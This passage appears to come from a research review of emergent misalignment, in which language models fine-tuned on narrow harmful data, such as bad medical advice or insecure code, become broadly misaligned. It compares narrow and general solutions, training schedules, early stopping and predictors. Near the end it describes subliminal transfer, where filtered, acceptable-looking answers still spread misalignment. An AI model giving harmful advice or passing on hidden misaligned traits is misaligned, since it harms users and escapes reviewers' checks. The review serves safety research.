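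They call a solution efficient if it reaches a low training loss with a small change to the weights. To measure this, they scaled each solution by a range of factors and recorded its loss on the medical data at each size. The narrow solutions typically had to be larger to reach their lowest loss, and that loss was still higher than the general solution's.

The two-weight model reproduces the difference in size. A change of length 0.3 along g lowers the loss to 0.005, while a change of the same length along m leaves it at 0.245. But both solutions eventually reach zero loss in this model, so it doesn't explain why the real narrow solutions had a higher loss even at their best size.

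To measure stability, Soligo and colleagues replaced the fine-tuned weights x with

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy

where y is random noise perpendicular to x. At every noise level ε, the training loss rose more for the narrow solution than for the general one, in all three forms.

This does not necessarily mean the narrow solution lies in a sharper basin. If y is as long as x, which keeps the total length constant, a larger solution receives more noise. In the two-weight model, noise of ε = 0.6 raises the average loss to 0.04 at the general solution and to 1.64 at the narrow one. Yet the Hessian is the same everywhere, so most flatness measures would rate the two solutions as equal. The stability test may therefore partly repeat the finding that narrow solutions are larger.

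Soligo and colleagues used a penalty to train models to the narrow solution, then removed it and continued training on the medical data alone. Both the steering vector and the adapters reverted to general misalignment. In the two-weight model, a network at (0, 1) would stay there, because its loss is already zero. The real narrow solutions moved, so they must have been on a slope of the medical loss, held in place by the penalty. Since training then reached the general solution, at least one route between the two solutions must have had no high barrier.

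Training a generally misaligned model with the penalty eventually made its misalignment narrow again. Training could therefore move between the two solutions in either direction, and the loss determined which one it reached.

### The link to pretraining

Soligo and colleagues also found that, for weight changes of the same size, the general misalignment solution changes the model's predictions on pretraining data more than the narrow one does. They suggest that pretraining gives models a broad, efficient concept of misalignment, and that fine-tuning can bring out this concept more easily than it can teach a narrow rule.

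This is plausible, but the measurement is weaker evidence for it than it might seem, because a direction that strongly affects the model's output will tend to change its predictions on many kinds of text, including medical answers and pretraining data. In slides about the work, Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that they did no pretraining experiments and that the influence of a concept on pretraining data is still poorly defined.

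In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) varied the pretraining of a small model on artificial sequences. Each task had two valid answers, one of which they arbitrarily labelled misaligned. After pretraining, they trained the model to give the aligned answer in every domain, then the misaligned one in a single domain. As the share of misaligned answers in pretraining rose from 32.5 to 100 per cent, the spread of misaligned answers to other domains rose from about 7 to 15 per cent on the hardest task, but stayed between 15 and 18 per cent on the easiest. Pretraining can therefore affect how far a narrow change spreads, but this experiment can't show that real models contain a general concept of evil.

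### An explanation or a forecast?

Soligo and colleagues had to find both solutions before they could compare them, and they found the general one by running the fine-tuning whose outcome they wanted to explain. They acknowledge in their slides that the measures lack a strong theoretical basis and that they did not validate the measures for prediction. A proper forecast would require choosing two candidate behaviours for a new dataset and measuring them before ordinary training starts.

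Part of the result is also unsurprising. Training lowers the loss on the medical data, so the general solution, found without a penalty, should have a lower loss than the narrow solution, found with one. The comparison still counts against the possibility that training missed a better narrow solution. It also shows that the general solution needs a smaller change to the weights, which a low loss alone would not guarantee.

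Comparing the target gradient with a known trait direction, as suggested for task vectors, might still predict the outcome. In the two-weight model, this gradient is three times as large along g as along m, which predicts the broad outcome before training. In a real model, the general direction might come from an earlier fine-tuning run on different data. Soligo and colleagues measured such directions in the activations of models trained on insecure code, bad medical advice and reckless sports advice, and found cosine similarities above 0.8 across the models.

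Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that directions were much less consistent across datasets. In a version of OLMo with 32 billion weights, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had one of −0.04. In the model trained on medical advice, removing its own direction from the activations reduced misaligned answers from 4.48 to 1.30 per cent, while removing the direction from insecure code increased them to 15.28 per cent. A forecast that uses a direction from another dataset might therefore work when the datasets are similar but fail badly when their formats differ.

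Springer and colleagues propose using their overlap score to assess the risk of emergent misalignment before deployment. But like weight monitoring, the score requires the fine-tuned weights, so it cannot be used to forecast misalignment before fine-tuning.

### The cost of recognising a medical question

In online discussion of the work, a reader asked why a model that is harmful in general should have a lower loss on medical data than one that is harmful only about medicine. One of the researchers suggested that the narrow model has to recognise medical questions, and that its mistakes raise the loss sharply. The training loss for an answer is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it, so a few confident mistakes can outweigh many small improvements.

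Suppose a generally misaligned model gives each training answer a probability of 0.8, for an average loss of 0.22. A narrowly misaligned model gives the answer a probability of 0.9 when it classifies the question as medical, but only 0.001 when it doesn't. If it misclassifies 5 per cent of the questions, its average loss is 0.45, even though its average probability, about 0.86, is higher than the general model's. Its loss is higher than the general model's whenever it misclassifies more than about 1.7 per cent of the questions.

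When all the training examples are medical, recognising the subject brings no benefit, so training does not favour building a detector for it. The reader raised the serious objection that language models are very good at recognising medical questions and could treat doubtful cases as medical, but even a very good detector can only add errors on these examples.

Training data that also include good advice on other subjects are a harder test of this explanation. A generally harmful model has a high loss on the good examples, so a detector becomes useful. Yet the model still became broadly misaligned when five-sixths of its data were good advice. Detection errors therefore don't seem to be the whole explanation, although the model may not have trained long enough to learn the distinction.

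Another commenter offered a related explanation that doesn't depend on errors. GPT-4o was given a short instruction to be subtly misaligned when it wrote the bad advice, and learning to always follow that instruction may be easier for a model than learning a rule about when to follow it. A change of personality needs only the same shift on every prompt, while a conditional rule has to make the shift depend on the prompt's content.

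These explanations are compatible with the geometric one and could explain why the narrow solution is less efficient and less stable. Errors in recognising the subject would raise its loss. The extra computation needed for a conditional rule could require a larger weight change and might also make the solution more sensitive to noise.

The loss on individual examples would help test the detector explanation. If the explanation is right, most of the narrow model's extra loss should come from a few medical questions that its detector missed. If the loss is slightly higher on nearly every question, something else is responsible. The narrow steering vectors would be a good case to test, because the same vector applies to every prompt and only the later layers can make its effect depend on the subject.

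### Can a different training schedule avoid it?

If a narrow solution with an equally low loss exists, training might reach it by a different path through weight space. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested this by varying the learning-rate schedule for one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, trained on one dataset of risky financial advice. For every pair of runs, they checked whether the one with the lower training loss was also better aligned on unrelated questions.

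In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, models whose training loss fell further generally became more misaligned. None of the 29 schedules gave clearly better alignment at a similar or lower loss. The largest difference in alignment between runs compared this way was 16 to 17 points out of 100 on a set of 24 questions, but it shrank to between 1.5 and 4.1 points on the largest sets, which had 200 to 320 questions.

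This agrees with Soligo and colleagues' results, in which the narrow solutions had a higher loss than the general ones and so would not have counted under Zhang and colleagues' test. The search also covered only one kind of change to training, and every run used the same data and starting model. Zhang and colleagues leave measuring the sharpness of these solutions to future work, so the experiment does not show whether flatness distinguishes narrow misalignment from broad.

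### Which behaviour comes first?

Stopping training earlier can do more to prevent broad misalignment than changing the schedule. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and tested them at regular checkpoints. Seven runs became broadly misaligned. By the last checkpoint without significant broad misalignment, the models in those runs had learned 93 per cent of the coding task on average. One run of DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion weights, reached that level after 8 of 40 steps.

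In models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, broad misalignment appeared much earlier, when they had learned about 39 per cent of the task on average. Stopping early could not prevent it without giving up a large part of the task. The two behaviours may have been harder to separate because the test questions dealt with harm and safety, which are closer to medicine than to code.

In the two-weight model, harm on other subjects is nine-tenths of harm on medical questions throughout training, which resembles the medical results more than the coding ones. For insecure code, the narrow task clearly takes fewer training steps to learn than the general solution, even if the general solution turns out to need a smaller change to the weights. Broad misalignment may also grow before Schreiber and Goldstein's test can detect it, since they looked for a statistically significant difference from a model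 trained on secure code.

Of the 12 models Schreiber and Goldstein trained on insecure code, only two became misaligned with both random seeds, and each had more than 200 billion weights. Soligo and colleagues report misalignment in every model they tested, and those had 0.5 to 32 billion weights. The training data probably explain much of this difference. Soligo and colleagues designed their datasets to cause misalignment more consistently than insecure code does, and Schreiber and Goldstein also found misalignment in all 12 models they trained on medical advice.

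### How the data shape the spread

General misalignment is stronger on some questions than on others. Li and colleagues took 822 questions from real users and used the original model's activations to measure how far each question was from the average training prompt. After fine-tuning, the model gave more harmful answers to the closer questions. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

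The measurement uses only the original model and the prompts, so it can forecast where misalignment will appear. However, the figure of −0.73 overstates how well distance predicts a single answer, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 questions and reported the best layer for each case. When they reworded a question or added random words to it, distance hardly predicted how the scores changed.

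The format of the training data also mattered. Li and colleagues rewrote the same content as advice or as computer code, for example by turning bad advice about donating blood into a function that returned it. Misalignment was about half as common on average with the code versions. The harmful content had hardly changed, but the prompts were less like the test questions.

Askin and colleagues trained models on harmful answers for one combination of task and subject at a time, such as tutoring about medicine or summarising text about sport. Misalignment spread more easily to the same task on another subject than to a different task on the same subject. In artificial data, where they could set the similarity of tasks and subjects exactly, changing the task again reduced the spread more than changing the subject did. An earlier version of the study, *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through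 the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer*, argues that misalignment from harmful examples doesn't spread uniformly.

In the artificial data, misalignment also spread further on tasks that the aligned model had learned well. This relation was weaker after controlling for how strongly the model had learned the misaligned answers in the first place, and it is based on only six tasks.

Reversing the change seemed to depend much less on the data. Askin and colleagues found that good answers for almost any combination of subject and request restored alignment. In *An Emergent Mirage*, a few good examples seemed to undo misalignment almost at once, mostly because the answers differed in length. With lengths equalised, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly.

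### Predictors need both the data and the model

Flatness and the local learning coefficient don't depend on the fine-tuning data, so they can't predict why the same model becomes broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on medical advice but much less so after fine-tuning on the same advice written as code. Zhang and colleagues argue more generally that the starting model alone doesn't determine the outcome, because fine-tuning it on different narrow datasets gives noticeably different scores on the same question.

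Zhang and colleagues could predict 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in alignment scores after fine-tuning from the starting model's activations on the same questions. The more a question's activations overlapped with those of the training prompts, the more similarly the two changed. In the middle of the network, this overlap explained about 84 per cent of the variation in how similar the changes were, compared with 3 per cent for overlap with random directions. Near the output, it explained only 26 per cent.

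Predictors that use only the data would also miss large differences between models. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on the same 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. Ministral-3-14B averaged 0.565 and Qwen3.8-27B averaged 0.001. Some of Ministral's score may come from a loss of ability, and Qwen's low score may reflect its unusual design, because the fine-tuning method changed attention components in only 16 of its 64 layers. Even so, a predictor that used only the datasets would have made the same prediction for both models.

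In *Alignment Forecasting*, by contrast, the choice of dataset mattered more than the choice of model. Chen and colleagues' system relied mostly on its rating of how broadly the data push towards misbehaviour, and this rating had a correlation of 0.79 with the number of failures that emerged. The study counted only changes larger than those a model shows after harmless fine-tuning, which may have hidden some differences between models.

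Reading the data can also fail completely when the harmful influence isn't visible in the text. Askin and colleagues had misaligned models answer ordinary questions, filtered out any misaligned answers and trained fresh copies of the original model on the rest. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average rate of misaligned answers rose from 6.7 to 57.6 per cent. Something in the training answers caused this rise, although a reader would have seen only acceptable answers. The target gradient depends on both the data and the model, so it might reveal such an influence before training, if researchers already have a direction for misalignment to compare it with.
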